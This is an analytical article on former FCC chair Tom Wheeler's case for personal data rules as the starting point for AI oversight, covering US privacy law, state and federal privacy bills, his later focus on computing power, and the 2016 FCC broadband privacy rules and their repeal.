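# Tom Wheeler on personal data rules as the starting point for AI oversight

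## The missing federal privacy law and Wheeler's complaint about it

Tom Wheeler is an American businessman and former regulator who argues that oversight of artificial intelligence should start with rules on personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, including what others infer about them. He led the trade associations of two industries he later regulated, cable television from 1979 to 1984 and wireless from 1992 to 2004, and then worked as a technology investor. From November 2013 to January 2017 he chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of telephone, broadcasting and, at times, broadband networks. Since then he has written on technology policy at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and at Harvard. His argument about AI grew out of his older complaint that the United States has no general law on what companies may do with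 personal data.

### A law for each kind of record

Congress has protected privacy one kind of record at a time. The Privacy Act of 1974 sets rules for the files federal agencies keep on people. A 1988 act bars video shops from disclosing what their customers rent, and a 1994 act restricts what state motor vehicle departments may release from driver records. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA, led to privacy rules for medical records. A 1998 act requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect data from children under 13. Banks have had their own statute since 1999. Much of this law depends on who holds the data. HIPAA binds hospitals, doctors and insurers, so it protects a heart-rate reading in a hospital file but usually not the same reading in a fitness app.

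Most of what remains falls to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. Deception is the simpler case to bring, such as when a company sells data after promising in its privacy policy not to. If a company openly discloses broad collection, the agency must instead show unfairness, which by statute means a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Under its general power over both kinds of practice, the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence.

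In the European Union, an organisation needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data, whereas an American company may generally use data unless a specific law forbids it. The EU rule comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and covers nearly every organisation that handles personal data, whatever its industry. The legal grounds include consent and a "legitimate interest" that the person's own rights do not outweigh. The organisation must also collect no more data than its purpose needs, a principle known as data minimisation, and people can see, correct, delete and move their data.

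### Wheeler's diagnosis

Wheeler (2018) writes in *The Root of the Matter*, a Harvard discussion paper, that American privacy rights developed "ad hoc". Some come from statutes, some from the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution, some from agencies such as the FCC, and some from private contracts. Congress has typically acted after a specific abuse. It passed the law on video rental records after those of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, were exposed, and the law on driver records after people used licence data to track users of abortion clinics. Wheeler names no such incident behind the medical or children's privacy laws. He complains that Congress never applied the same concepts to the internet as a whole, which collects more information about people than video shops did.

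Wheeler also argues that the gap came to matter once scattered personal records could be combined. Personal information used to be fairly safe because no one held all of it. The bank knew what people spent, the postman saw their political mail, and the motor vehicle department knew what they drove. Wheeler dates the change to 1978, when IBM introduced software that could match records across databases. High costs kept such matching inside large institutions until cheap computers and the internet removed that barrier. Cookies, the small files that websites place on a user's device, then let advertisers follow a person from site to site, and smartphones added the person's location. If he is right, a separate law for each kind of record misses much of the harm, because the harm comes from combining records.

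Wheeler's claim about ownership is weaker. He writes that American law, unlike the European Union's, does not generally treat a person's information as their property. But EU law protects personal data as a fundamental right, and the GDPR does not make anyone the owner of that data. This matters because an owner can sell a thing for good, while a person who consents under the GDPR can withdraw that consent later. Wheeler falls back on the more modest claim that people should at least control whether their information is collected.

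### The four myths

Wheeler says companies spent more than a decade fending off rules with four reassurances, which he calls myths. One is that users control their data. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), told Congress so 45 times in two hearings in 2018, according to a *Washington Post* count that Wheeler cites. Wheeler compares this control to a choice under extortion, because a user who refuses loses the service. He adds that the settings did not always work, citing an Associated Press report that Google went on storing the locations of people who had switched tracking off. That report describes Google's settings in 2018, but the complaint about all-or-nothing consent does not depend on it.

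Wheeler disputes the idea that privacy policies protect people. He cites Carnegie Mellon University researchers, who found that the median policy among top websites was 2,514 words long, and that reading the policies of every site an average American visits would take 76 eight-hour working days. He took the figure from a March 2012 article in *The Atlantic*, so it reflects browsing habits from that time or earlier. It also assumes an exceptionally diligent reader. At 250 words a minute, a policy of that length takes ten minutes to read, so 76 working days would be enough for about 3,600 policies, or ten new ones every day of the year. Still, even a tenth of that reading would take more than a working week, and Wheeler's other point, that a company can rewrite its policy whenever it likes, remains valid.

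The third reassurance is that people trade their data for a free service and get fair value. Wheeler accepts that this was once roughly true, when a user told Google what to look for and saw a related advertisement. He argues that companies have since taken more data in return without saying so. His evidence is a list drawn from Zuckerberg's written answers to Congress, in which Facebook acknowledged recording purchases on other companies' sites, nearby Wi-Fi points and cell towers, users' address books and, on Android phones, their call logs. The list is good evidence that the bargain changed and that few users could have known its terms, but it doesn't show whether they would have refused. Wheeler grants that data-based services have left people "significantly better off".

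Last comes anonymity. Researchers at MIT and the Université catholique de Louvain found that four data points were enough to pick out a person in supposedly anonymous phone data 95 percent of the time. Their study, published in 2013, used fifteen months of location records from 1.5 million people. What it measured was uniqueness: four places and times matched only one trail in the data. Putting a name to that trail takes outside knowledge of where someone was on four occasions, though for anyone who posts photographs online that is not much to ask. The study's age, if anything, makes it cautious, since its locations came from phone masts and were coarser than what a smartphone app can record today. Wheeler's claim that no data is truly anonymous goes further than this, because a count of how many people passed through a station need not identify any of them. (His comparison with fingerprints,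 which he says take twelve points to match, rests on a French manual of 1931.)

Wheeler concludes that the law should let companies use personal data, but only with permission. He wants opt-in, where a company asks before it collects data. He thinks opt-out, where a company may use the data until the person objects, leaves people trying to recover information they no longer control. He also calls for data minimisation and for portability, which is a person's right to move their data to another service. He bases all of these rules on the common-law duty of care. His consent requirement is stricter than the GDPR's, which often lets a company with a legitimate interest use data without consent.

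### What the states did

California passed the first general consumer privacy law in 2018, after Congress had repealed the FCC's privacy rules for internet providers, and other states followed. *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026), a release from a trade association of technology firms, puts the total at 23 states, including Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont, which joined in 2026. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, counts 24, probably because it includes Florida, whose law covers only a few very large companies. The Oklahoma and Louisiana laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and Alabama's on May 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026). Vermont's takes effect in 2028.

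The state laws are more alike than the word "patchwork" suggests. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove (2026), in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, describes a common pattern. Companies give notice of what data they collect but remain largely free to decide what to collect. People can ask to see, correct, delete or move their data, and can opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Most of the laws require opt-in consent for sensitive data. State attorneys general handle most of the enforcement. Individuals can almost never sue, and California allows them to do so only for security failures.

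Wheeler was complaining about notice and opt-out in 2018. Privacy advocates have been just as unimpressed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, graded 19 state laws with a consumer group in 2025 and gave eight of them an F and none an A, according to EPIC's *Oklahoma, Alabama enact weak privacy laws* (2026). Maryland is an exception, with a strict minimisation rule. Even in California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to ban the sale of sensitive data, according to Consumer Reports' *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data*.

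### Three attempts in Congress

Congress has considered three general privacy bills since 2022. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022 combined national consumer rights with a duty of data minimisation, and would have overridden state privacy laws with some exceptions. The American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) of 2024 had a senior sponsor from each party, Democratic senator Maria Cantwell and Republican representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers. Neither got a vote on the House floor, as Mondaq's *SECURE Data Act* notes. A major reason was that they would have overridden state law. In *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026), the privacy lawyer David Saunders says that lawmakers from California and other states would not support bills that cancelled their own states' rules. He also thinks Congress ranks privacy below the economy, immigration and national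 security.

Republican Representative John Joyce introduced the SECURE Data Act, the bill now before Congress, on April 22, 2026. Following the common state model, it would let people see, delete and move their data and opt out of its sale, of targeted advertising and of certain automated decisions, and it would require consent for the use of sensitive data. Data brokers, the firms that trade in personal data, would have to register with the FTC, according to the sponsors' summary in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committees on Energy and Commerce and Financial Services Introduce Pair of Privacy Bills*. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the law, and individuals could not sue under it. The law would displace any state provision that "relates to" its own. In *SECURE Data Act*, Zweifel-Keegan and Botero expect this wording to override state consumer privacy laws and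 data broker registries, and possibly some industry-specific laws.

Its minimisation rule has drawn particular criticism. A company could collect what is reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed, and it would write that disclosure itself. EPIC's Caitriona Fitzgerald told a House hearing in June that this lets businesses keep doing as they please under policies that few people read, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), which is the same problem Wheeler describes in his second myth. Some Republicans also had doubts. Kat Cammack of Florida wanted a plain opt-in before companies share data, and Cliff Bentz of Oregon admitted to clicking "yes" without reading.

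By September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, was telling Quinlan that the chance of a general privacy law passing in 2026 was "vanishingly small". Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Members of Congress are still pursuing smaller measures, as before. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) reports that House negotiators agreed in June on privacy and data broker provisions for a children's online safety bill. On December 3, Congresswoman April McClain Delaney, a Democrat, introduced a bill on the administration's own handling of personal data, which she announced in *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026).

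### Floor or ceiling

The dispute over state law is about whether a federal statute should be a ceiling, which replaces state rules with a single standard, or a floor, which sets a minimum and lets states go further, as HIPAA does for medical records. Republicans and most of the industry want a ceiling. The Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act presents a uniform federal framework for digital privacy* makes the free-market case that companies would face one predictable set of duties and people would have the same protection wherever they live. Democrats have backed a floor and a right for individuals to sue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said at the June hearing that under a ceiling, Maryland could no longer bar the sale of its residents' sensitive data, and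 Californians could no longer delete their data from every broker in one step.

There is a reasonable case for leaving things as they are. Rules for one industry can fit its work: hospitals, unlike video shops, need to share records among doctors. States can also act while Congress is stuck, and can revise their laws later. *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* explains that Delaware's amendments, which take effect in January 2027, extend its protection of sensitive data to neural data and to inferences that reveal sensitive traits. Differing state laws cost companies money, but Byte Back finds most states converging on one model, which makes the cost easier to bear. A weak federal law that barred stronger state rules could undo these advantages. EPIC (2026) told Congress that passing the SECURE Data Act would be worse than passing no federal privacy bill.

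Wheeler's case against the present system is stronger on its gaps in coverage than on the need for a federal statute as such. By the trade association's count, 27 states still have no general privacy law, and their residents depend on the FTC and older statutes that cover particular kinds of records. A federal law would cover these residents, but one in the form of the SECURE Data Act would extend notice and opt-out nationwide and remove the few state rules that come closer to what Wheeler asked for. He objects to letting companies set the terms of collection and calling the result consent, and Congress could pass a national privacy law without changing that.

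## Why Wheeler puts personal data before AI

In June 2023, about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Wheeler turned his complaint about privacy law into an argument about AI. Technology executives were asking Congress to regulate them, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed a federal agency to license the most capable AI systems. Wheeler responded in Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, where he argued for starting with data as part of his answer to what to regulate.

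### Three groups of harm

Wheeler thinks a single rule for all AI would be too strict for a video game and too lax for software that could threaten critical infrastructure. He therefore sorts the harms into three groups. The first group consists of old abuses that AI makes easier. He cites an FTC warning that a scammer can imitate a relative's voice from three seconds of recorded speech. Software used by employers and landlords can discriminate against applicants. Wheeler asks only for enforcement against these abuses, because statutes already forbid fraud and discrimination and four federal agencies had announced they would apply them to AI.

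Wheeler next turns to digital abuses that existed before chatbots and that Congress never dealt with: loss of privacy, uncompetitive markets, manipulation, and the spread of lies and hate. He puts the unknown harms of AI itself last. For these harms, he wants a duty of care on companies, access to the models for outside researchers and officials, and an agency that can react quickly.

Wheeler writes that for decades the dominant digital companies have gathered personal information, hoarded it as a corporate asset, and used the market power it gave them to control what people see. He calls this collection the "gateway drug" of digital exploitation, because platforms that sell targeted advertising always have a reason to collect more. AI extends the practice, since developers trained large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on what people had written, filmed and said online, and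 AI also makes it practical to analyse audio and video of everyone. The leading AI companies are largely the old platform companies, which already had the data and the computing power. He concludes that no one can deal with AI's effects on privacy, competition, manipulation and misinformation "without first dealing with" what the platforms were already doing.

Some steps in this argument are weaker than others. To show how fast AI's need for data was growing, Wheeler repeats a report that GPT-4 had a trillion parameters, far more than GPT-3, and describes parameters as a measure of training data. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, so the increase shows that models grew but doesn't measure how much personal data was used to train them. The claim that companies lead in AI because of their users' data also fits OpenAI poorly, although it fits Microsoft, OpenAI's backer, better.

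Wheeler overstates his case when he calls any other order "impossible". AI may worsen an old harm, but the law does not have to address that harm first. Congress could require labels on AI-made video, as Wheeler wants, without regulating data collection. New York City did not need a privacy statute to pass a law he cites, which requires employers to tell job applicants that AI is reviewing their applications and to let third parties audit the software.

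Wheeler's argument for starting with personal data rules is strongest for harms that depend on personal data. A company cannot use AI to exploit a detailed profile of someone if the law has kept it from building the profile. The argument is weaker for misinformation, because a forger can fake a photograph of a politician without knowing anything about the people who will see it.

Wheeler does have one good example of a data law that predated chatbots but still affected one. In June 2023 Google offered its AI chatbot Bard in 180 countries but not in the EU or Canada, reportedly because of their privacy rules. Google released it in the EU a month later, after making changes it had discussed with the Irish data protection regulator.

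Wheeler put the claim more cautiously that October at the launch of his book *Techlash*. In Brookings' transcript of the event, also titled *Techlash* (2023), he asked whether the country could deal with AI while privacy, competition and "truth and trust" remained unresolved. His reasons for doubt were that these problems feed AI and that AI makes them worse.

### Data as an asset, and the two duties

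Wheeler sets out the economic theory behind this in his 2018 paper. A company gathers data at almost no cost, can use it again and again, and can make it more valuable by combining it with other data. A factory, by contrast, burns its coal once, and a steel car part starts to lose value as soon as it leaves the press. But some data goes out of date, such as a record that someone was shopping for a fridge last spring, so the theory applies best to profiles that a company keeps updating.

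Wheeler's main example is Facebook. As more people joined, the company learned more about them and targeted its content better, which kept them on the site longer and produced still more data. A newcomer with a better product would have lacked the data to compete. Facebook could also buy its challengers, as it did in 2012 when it paid $1 billion for Instagram. It later acquired Onavo, whose software tracked web traffic, to identify other services that might threaten it. In this paper, Wheeler called personal information an "entry drug" to market dominance and predicted that the companies with the most data stood to dominate AI.

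Wheeler reasons that if combining data both exposes people and shuts out competitors, companies have obligations to both groups. They owe people a duty of care, the common-law duty to foresee the harm their activities may cause and take reasonable steps to prevent it. His precedent is the steam railway, whose locomotives threw out hot cinders that set barns alight. The legal test became whether the railway had taken reasonable precautions, such as fitting a screen to the smokestack.

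They owe competitors a duty to deal, which obliges whoever controls an essential asset to let others use it on fair terms, though not for free. English common law applied this duty to innkeepers and ferrymen, and American law later applied it to telegraph, railway and telephone companies. Wheeler's best modern example is AT&T, which settled an antitrust suit in 1956 by agreeing to license about 8,600 existing patents without charge. These included the patents on the transistor, and Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said the decision let the semiconductor industry "really get started".

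The two duties can conflict, since protecting a person's privacy favors having fewer companies hold their data, while the duty to deal favors having more. Wheeler recognizes this and says the duty to deal does not override privacy. He points to British open banking rules, which require the nine largest banks to give other firms access to a customer's account data if the customer consents. This works for a bank account but less well for an address book or a message thread, where one person's consent hands over information about others.

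From the duty of care Wheeler derives seven requirements for companies:

1. Tell people in simple terms what data the company collects.
2. Give them real control over collection, including any sharing with third parties.
3. Give them real control over use, including a right to review the information and edit it where appropriate.
4. Stop demanding data as the price of an essential service, or of one that has no competitor.
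5. Design products with privacy in mind, and collect only the data a product needs to work.
6. Protect the data after collecting it.
7. Let people move their data from one database to another.

Courts usually apply the duty of care after someone has been harmed, by asking whether the defendant behaved reasonably. Wheeler lists rules for companies to follow before any harm occurs, so Congress or an agency would have to write them. Portability also has more to do with competition than with carelessness.

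Wheeler sums up his approach as "permission, not prohibition", in answer to the industry's praise of "permissionless innovation". A company could keep using personal data if the person agreed, and he rejects the idea that the only alternative to unlimited use is the end of online services. He also stresses that the permission would come from that person, so no official would have to approve a product. But the fourth and fifth requirements go further than the slogan. Taken literally, they would stop a company from collecting surplus data even from a user who had clicked "yes". They need to, because Wheeler himself thinks people agree to privacy policies they have not read.

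### What "first" means

Wheeler's argument that personal data rules should come first applies only to the digital abuses. He doesn't ask prosecutors to wait for a privacy law before they pursue AI fraud, or make such a law a condition for safety rules on advanced models. He kept to the same division in May 2024 when he spoke to Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2024) in *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare.

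Wheeler has also not made a privacy law his top request to Congress. In November 2023, shortly after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, the former federal prosecutor Preet Bharara asked him on a CAFE podcast for the one or two most important things Congress should do. Wheeler named a duty of care, which Senator Chuck Schumer had just proposed for AI, and an expert agency. He discussed personal data only later, when Bharara brought up copyright. The duty had also widened since 2018, when it applied to companies that collect personal data. Wheeler now described one that would require anyone who builds or uses an AI model to foresee and reduce the harm it might do.

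Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, had given a practical reason for this preference at the Brookings event. He supported a privacy bill but feared that Congress would pass it and then do nothing about monopoly or foreign interference. An agency could go on to address those problems too.

Wheeler wants a new agency to oversee codes of conduct. It would choose a problem, set a deadline and publish its analysis with possible remedies. A group from industry, civil society and government would then draft a code for the agency to edit, approve and enforce. American stockbrokers already work under a similar arrangement, in which an industry body, FINRA, writes rules and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. Wheeler wants a new body because he ran the FCC under a statute from 1934. He is wary of the licences Altman proposed because they protect the companies that already hold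 them. Bennet and Senator Peter Welch introduced a bill for such an agency in May 2023. Alan Rozenshtein, one of the Lawfare interviewers, objected that AI has uses across the whole of government, so each agency may need its own experts. Wheeler replied that the new agency would lend its expertise to the others, and that road safety and drug regulators would keep their present work.

### From data to computing power

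Wheeler's emphasis had begun to shift by the time of the Lawfare interview. When Rozenshtein mentioned the high cost of computing, Wheeler said that AI was "really a hardware issue" and that the concentration of hardware was what mattered. In December 2025 he warned that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI computing power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). A month later he gave roughly the same figure for the world's cloud computing, which is the capacity that companies rent out. The two measures differ because firms such as Meta run large AI data centres for their own use, but three companies hold a large share of the rental market however it is counted.

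Wheeler (2025) returned to the older complaint in slides from that December, writing that government was already behind on AI because it had never set expectations for the online platforms. This claim is milder than the one from 2023. He blamed past inaction for government's current weak position but did not imply that Congress must now fix the platforms before it turns to AI.

Wheeler treated data differently in January 2026, when he addressed the European Parliament. In the published version, Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), he names data, computing power and models as three chokepoints that could let a few companies decide who builds AI applications. He recommends portability, interoperability and shared access for data, all of which would help more companies obtain it, but he doesn't mention opt-in or data minimisation. This may be partly because his European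 audience already had the GDPR.

In his advice to Congress a month later, Wheeler again argues that one issue must be addressed first, but that issue is now access to AI infrastructure instead of the platforms' data practices. In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), he looks back at the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and proposes two steps. Companies would first have to offer computing power, models and other essential inputs on fair terms. Safety audits, consumer protection and antitrust enforcement would follow. "Step two is impossible without step one," he writes, because no one can audit a system without access to it. He mentions privacy as one of the problems that platforms passed on to the public, along with misinformation and harm to children.

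Wheeler's reason for the new order is weaker than his reason for the old one, because auditors and competitors need different kinds of access. A regulator could inspect a model that its owner refused to license to anyone, much as a bank examiner reads accounts that rival banks never see. Wheeler's two steps make sense as a plan for competition, but safety audits do not depend on them.

The rest of his 2026 writing is mostly about who controls AI. With Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, he argued in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026) that exploiting privacy had been a business decision and that an expert agency should hold AI companies to account. In May, he and Ramzanali returned to the infrastructure that applications need in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* (2026). In July, he called for enforceable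 international standards on access to models and computing power in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), which does not mention privacy.

In September Wheeler turned to self-regulation in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026). At the end of that month President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on audits and internal controls. Trump said the companies "have to self-police", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Wheeler objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope of their own oversight. He had made much the same objection to privacy policies in 2018. In November he warned in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a crash could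 let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

### Other places to start

Cameron Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary who has written on privacy at Brookings, treats a federal privacy law as a first step in regulating AI rather than a complete solution. For example, the ADPPA, the failed privacy bill of 2022, would have barred discriminatory uses of personal data and made large companies assess the risks of their algorithms. Wheeler could accept nearly all of this, since he wants other tools for fraud and unknown harms. But Kerry's position doesn't require other AI rules to wait for a privacy law. That makes it easier to defend, and it still gives Congress a good reason to pass one.

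The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, also wants a general federal privacy law, but one that would make opt-out the usual rule and override state laws. ITIF worries that opt-in would deprive useful services of data and burden people with consent requests. The second worry is fair, because people who ignore privacy policies will probably click through consent boxes too. Wheeler's best reply is his fifth requirement, a limit on collection, which protects even people who never read anything. He could add that passing a federal privacy law first achieves little if companies can go on collecting much the same data.

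Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to January 2025, wanted agencies to use the powers they already had. Wheeler has quoted with approval her remark that there is "no AI exemption to the laws on the books", and they agree on fraud and discrimination. They disagree about the digital abuses, which Wheeler thinks existing law does not adequately address. The limits on the FTC's power over data collection support his view. On competition, Baer and Wheeler (2026) argue in *Too little, too late* that antitrust enforcement after the fact is too slow for technology markets. The government's search case against Google supports their argument about speed, since it took almost four years to reach a ruling that Google had broken the law and another year to reach remedies. But those remedies included sharing some search data with competitors, so the court used a statute from 1890 to impose something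 close to a duty to deal.

Walker (2026) makes Google's case for existing law in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, proposing to adapt it for widely used AI applications. For the most advanced models, he proposes that an industry-backed body set safety standards under federal oversight and verify voluntary audits. Wheeler also wants industry to help write standards, but he would have an agency approve and enforce them.

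California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, before the country has a general privacy law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from The Paypers, a payments news site. Illinois will also become the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

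If Wheeler means that AI legislation has to wait for a privacy statute, these laws show otherwise. Illinois's audit requirement also counts against his February 2026 claim, because the state did not first open models or computing power to competitors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which supported all three laws, describes a different order. Companies would first disclose their safety procedures and tests, and legislators would then use that evidence to write targeted rules. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding regulation.

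Wheeler can reply that the three states were legislating about the unknown harms of AI, and that he never made data rules a condition for addressing those harms. The laws cover safety plans, incidents and audits, so a developer could comply with all of them and still build a detailed profile of each user.

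## The 2016 broadband privacy rules and their repeal

In October 2016, while Wheeler was chairman, the FCC voted three to two to adopt opt-in rules that applied only to companies selling internet connections, such as Comcast, AT&T and Verizon. Congress repealed the rules the following spring. In *Can Europe Lead on Privacy?*, Wheeler likens them to the European rules and blames corporate lobbying for their repeal.

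### Broadband under telephone law

American law regulates a "telecommunications service", such as the telephone, far more strictly than an "information service", such as email. Until 2015 the FCC treated broadband as an information service, and the FTC policed providers' privacy practices. That year Wheeler's FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service, mainly to secure net neutrality, the principle that a provider may not block or slow particular websites. A federal appeals court upheld the change in 2016.

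Reclassification also moved oversight of broadband privacy from the FTC to the FCC. The FTC's statute exempts common carriers, a legal category that includes telephone companies, so the FTC lost its power over broadband. Broadband instead came under section 222 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996. Section 222 requires carriers to keep customers' information confidential. With a few exceptions, a carrier needs a customer's approval to use or disclose records such as the destination, location and amount of the customer's calls for anything other than providing the service. The FCC doubted that its detailed telephone rules would suit the internet, so it exempted broadband from them until it could write new ones.

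### What the rules required

The new rules in the FCC's *Protecting the Privacy of Customers of Broadband and Other Telecommunications Services* (2016) based the kind of customer permission required mainly on how sensitive the data was.

| Data or use | Permission needed |
|---|---|
| Browsing and app history, content of communications, precise location, health, financial and children's information, Social Security numbers, and telephone call records | Opt-in |
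| Other customer information, such as a billing address | Opt-out |
| New uses of data collected under an earlier privacy policy, sensitive or not | Opt-in |
| Delivering the service, billing for it and protecting it from fraud | None |

The 2016 rules treated all browsing history as sensitive, including visits to ordinary websites. The FCC thought a provider could not reliably separate sensitive visits from the rest, and that a site most people find harmless may be sensitive for a few.

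Providers also had to explain at the point of sale what data they collected, how they used it and what kinds of companies received it. If they changed the policy significantly, they had to notify customers directly. They had to take "reasonable" security measures, which the FCC declined to list. After a harmful data breach, they had 30 days to tell customers, and seven business days to tell the FCC, the FBI and the Secret Service if the breach affected 5,000 people or more. They could not refuse service to customers who would not give up privacy rights, but they could offer a discount in return for data if they explained the terms and got consent.

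The FCC's rules encouraged providers to collect less data but did not require it, which fell short of what Wheeler asked for in 2018. The Benton Institute's *FCC Chairman Tom Wheeler* quotes a statement that the rules "simply require broadband Internet access providers to ask for permission first".

### The car dealer's telephone and its website

In his March 2017 op-ed *How the Republicans Sold Your Privacy to Internet Providers*, Wheeler gives the example of someone shopping for a car by smartphone. The phone company may not sell the fact that this person has been calling dealerships, but it can capture and sell the fact that they contacted dealers over the internet, even on the same phone and network. Wheeler says the FCC had "extended those same protections" from the telephone to the internet.

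That is fair for Wheeler's own example, since both the old telephone rules and the 2016 rules required opt-in consent before a company sold customers' records to an outside company, call records in the first case and browsing records in the second. But the old rules also let a carrier use call records to market its own communications services unless the customer objected, while the 2016 rules required opt-in consent to use sensitive data even for a provider's own marketing. The FCC acknowledged that it was moving away from the telephone rules' approach, in which the kind of consent depended on the purpose of the use. It also extended protection to applicants and former customers, and rewrote the telephone rules to match the new ones.

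Wheeler extended the principle of telephone privacy to broadband, but the FCC applied it through new and partly stricter rules. In *FCC Releases Broadband Privacy Order with Major Implications for All Telecommunications Carriers*, the law firm Kelley Drye told clients that the rules were a significant departure from the existing framework. Several House Democrats had complained in May 2016 that the proposal would go "well beyond the traditional framework", according to the Congressional Record. O'Rielly argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly* that the requirements exceeded the FCC's authority.

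His example also overstates what the repeal allowed on its own. Congress cancelled the rules but left section 222 in place, and it still covered broadband in 2017 because broadband was classified as a telecommunications service. Section 222 protects records of where a customer's traffic goes, so a provider that sold identifiable browsing records that summer would probably have broken the statute. Supporters of the repeal told the House that the FCC could still act case by case (Congressional Record, 2017). In the Benton Institute's *Commissioners of the FTC and FCC are worried about your online privacy*, commissioners from both agencies warned that no privacy rules would govern broadband providers. That was true of detailed rules, but the statute still applied. Wheeler's example became accurate only when the FCC stopped classifying broadband as a telecommunications service, which it decided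 to do that December.

### The case against the rules

Ajit Pai voted against the rules as a commissioner and became FCC chairman in January 2017. That April he defended the repeal in an op-ed with Maureen Ohlhausen, the acting head of the FTC. Pai and Ohlhausen argued that the government had no reason to hold internet providers to a stricter standard than platform companies such as Google and Facebook. The advocacy group Public Knowledge reprinted the op-ed with its own objections.

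They relied on a 2016 paper by Peter Swire, a former privacy adviser to President Clinton, and his colleagues. Swire's group found that providers had "neither comprehensive nor unique access" to people's online activity, and that the most commercially valuable information came from other sources, such as searches and social media. According to the Benton Institute's *Reversing Obama's FCC Regulations*, AT&T likewise argued that platforms, browsers and operating systems collected the most data and that the rules had "literally nothing" to do with them.

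The FCC had answered in its order that a provider sees everything a customer sends over its network, except what encryption hides. Only Google, Facebook and Twitter could track people across more than a tenth of the million most popular websites, and none of them reached more than about a quarter of web pages. Both sides could be right, because a provider sees more of the web than Google does, but Google knows what a person typed into the search box, and advertisers pay more for that.

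Wheeler also told Republican legislators that a user can "instantaneously" switch search engines but cannot avoid the network, according to Next TV's *Wheeler to Hill*. About 51 percent of Americans had only one company offering home broadband at 25 megabits per second. Pai and Ohlhausen countered that Google had an estimated 81 percent of desktop searches, while Verizon, the largest mobile provider, had 35 percent of its market. Their comparison leaves out home broadband, where people can choose only among the companies that have wired their street. But Wheeler's point about switching is hard to reconcile with his 2018 comparison of the platforms' terms to extortion.

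Swire's paper also argued from encryption, which usually lets a provider see which website a customer visits but not which page. Some companies told the FCC that 70 percent of internet traffic would be encrypted by the end of 2016. The FCC thought this was the wrong measure, because video makes up so much of the traffic. A film in the highest definition could use more than 40 gigabytes, while a web page about pancreatic cancer could use less than 2 megabytes. The agency cited research that about 84 percent of health sites and 97 percent of news sites did not yet encrypt. Most of the web now encrypts by default, so those figures are badly out of date and Swire's argument is stronger. But it does not refute Wheeler's example, because a provider can usually still see the name of a car dealer's website, which is enough to reveal the visit.

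Pai and Ohlhausen also wrote that providers had "never planned to sell your individual browsing history". According to Telecompetitor, Comcast said after the vote that it did not sell such histories, and AT&T said its protections would stay the same. These statements answer the headlines of the time better than they answer the rules, which covered the use of data as well as its sale. A provider can charge a carmaker to reach people who have visited dealers' websites without giving the carmaker their names.

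Providers had built advertising businesses on browsing data. AT&T had offered some customers cheaper broadband if they let it track their browsing, and Verizon ran its own programme. Both companies asked customers to opt in, which the FCC took as evidence that the industry already treated such data as sensitive. But Verizon had also inserted tracking codes into customers' mobile traffic that they could not delete, for a long time without telling them. In March 2016 it paid $1.35 million to settle the matter with the FCC.

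The opponents had a stronger argument for holding providers and platforms to one standard. Wheeler had told a House subcommittee in November 2015 that consumers deserved "a uniform expectation of privacy", and Pai (2016) quoted him in Senate testimony. The FTC's commissioners under President Obama had unanimously called rules for providers alone "not optimal". The FCC could not have applied its rules to platforms, because section 222 covers only carriers.

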